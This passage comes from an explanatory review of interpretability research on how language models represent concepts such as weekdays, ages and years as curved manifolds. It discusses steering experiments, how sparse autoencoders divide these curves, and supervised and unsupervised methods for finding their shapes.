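The steering results are stronger evidence because they come from interventions. Moving along the weekday curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line tended to make the probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and in some tasks, near the midpoint, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer. On average, straight-line steering strayed 2.8 times as far as steering along the curve. If the representations lay evenly along a straight line, the two paths would be the same, so the difference shows that the bends affect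 the output.

The experiment's design favours the curve. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the straying under straight-line steering could therefore come from losing other information about the prompt. A fairer comparison would use a straight line within the same 64 components.

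The curve also passes exactly through the average for every answer. Each average comes from activations that lead the model to give that answer, only a few layers before the output, so it isn't surprising that the model gives the answers in order along the curve. Straight lines between neighbouring averages might work just as well. The team could run a better test with the ages, by fitting the curve to every second age and checking whether the points in between produce the missing ones.

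Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the behaviour manifold and had an optimiser search for activations that would produce the outputs along it. The optimiser started from a straight line and never used the activation manifold, but its paths bent towards that manifold. Their agreement with the manifold, measured by R² (1 means the path lies exactly on it), was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.24 for straight lines.

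This result is harder to attribute to how the team drew the curve. But the fit for ages is only moderate, and the score doesn't measure movement in directions the activation curve doesn't extend in.

The method also works on surfaces. The team assigned ordinary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words, produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. Since the arrangement was arbitrary, the model could learn it only from the prompt. The team fitted a smooth sheet through the average activations, using the known grid positions as coordinates. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed the predicted row with little effect on the column, and moving along the other changed the column. Distances along the activation sheet had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behaviour sheet, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances in activation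 space.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues could average activations by weekday because they knew each question's answer. Sparse autoencoders don't need such labels, but they describe activations with straight directions, so a curve has to be built from several features. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen:

- In **compact capture**, a small fixed group of features spans the axes that the curve occupies. For a flat ring, two features can be enough, with strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ and a constant that moves the centre back into place. Both features take part in representing the whole ring.
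- In **shattering**, each feature responds to one short stretch. Twelve features could each cover 30 degrees of the ring, with one switching off as the next switches on.
- In **dilution**, many features cover overlapping stretches, and several are active at once. The group is much larger than the number of axes requires, and no small part of it describes the whole curve.

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which one has occurred.

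Bhalla and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They made 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips, and placed each in its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained autoencoders that could use between 3 and 25 features at a time. The shapes shattered when very few features were active and became diluted when many were active. Compact capture occurred only in between.

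The team found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19, then rebuilt curves for concepts such as temperature and age using more and more features. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of axes each curve needs, then levelled off.

The features for years show that a curve can be divided in more than one way at once. Some responded to a particular decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years. A last-digit feature responds alike to 1953 and 1963, which are a decade apart, so someone looking only at that feature would miss the order of the years.

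Different autoencoders learned different individual features, but their descriptions of positions on the same curve agreed closely, so the curves are unlikely to be artefacts of one autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dilution also explains why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since pushing activations in one straight direction soon moves them off the curve.

### Shapes chosen in advance

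In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the concept, wrote prompts in which little else varied, and labelled every activation. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also supplied the order of the points. A sceptic could object that such methods mostly confirm shapes people already expect.

The objection is strongest against the isometry scores for letters and ages, where the supplied order almost guarantees a high value. It is weaker for weekdays and months, because the team took the order from the angle of each average in the first two principal components. Computing the averages still required labels, however. Modell and colleagues' test can also fail, as it did for years on the ordinary scale. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on knowing how a concept's values relate, and say that an unsupervised method would apply much more widely.

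One response is to make several shapes compete. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, specify the distances that each candidate shape would produce, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters. For each shape, they look for the linear projection W that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2,$$

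where $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ its label and d the distance that the shape assigns to two labels. They then compare how well the projections reproduce those distances on held-out activations.

The method was tested on three small models, with prompts that gave dates for three people and then asked a question about them. A circle fitted the dates best when the question was who came first, and separate clusters fitted best when it was who was born in a particular season. Adding noise to the subspace the method found made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

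However, a projection that uses labels is very flexible. If each of the twelve months had its own perpendicular direction, some projection would place them exactly on a circle, on a line or along the outline of Chari and Pachter's elephant. Holding out prompts doesn't prevent this if the same months appear in both halves of the data. Leaving out whole months would be a stricter test. This flexibility may be one reason why the scores for different shapes are often close, as Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the comparison on many splits of the data and accepted the best-scoring shape only if its score differed significantly from every other shape's, but they could only select a shape that was on their list.

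Persistent cohomology doesn't need a list of shapes or an order for the points, and researchers used it to find the grid-cell torus without the rat's position. But it needs many more points than the seven weekday averages provide. Choi and Weber leave applying topological methods to emotions for future work.

Bhalla and colleagues try to discover shapes from the activity of sparse-autoencoder features. They set $s_i$ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

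$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after controlling for all the others. Features with a positive link tend to be active together, as in compact capture, while those with a negative link tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. The team groups features with strong links, positive or negative, and uses PCA to check whether each group's activity has few dimensions.

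One test compared Ising links with other ways of grouping features, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, but the cosine similarity between feature directions didn't. A feature UMAP could therefore scatter the parts of a single curve across the map. With only nine features, the test is too small to show how often this happens.

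The search needed no concept labels to recover groups for temperature, colours and political bias in Llama. It also found a shape the team hadn't known about, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The approach can therefore discover shapes as well as confirm them, although a person still has to work out what each group represents.

Dilution makes the search unreliable because it mixes positive and negative links within a group. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the study, says grouping features after training probably isn't the most efficient method and that new designs are in development. The study's steering experiments covered temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays, but not the newly discovered shape, so there is no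 causal evidence yet that Llama uses it.
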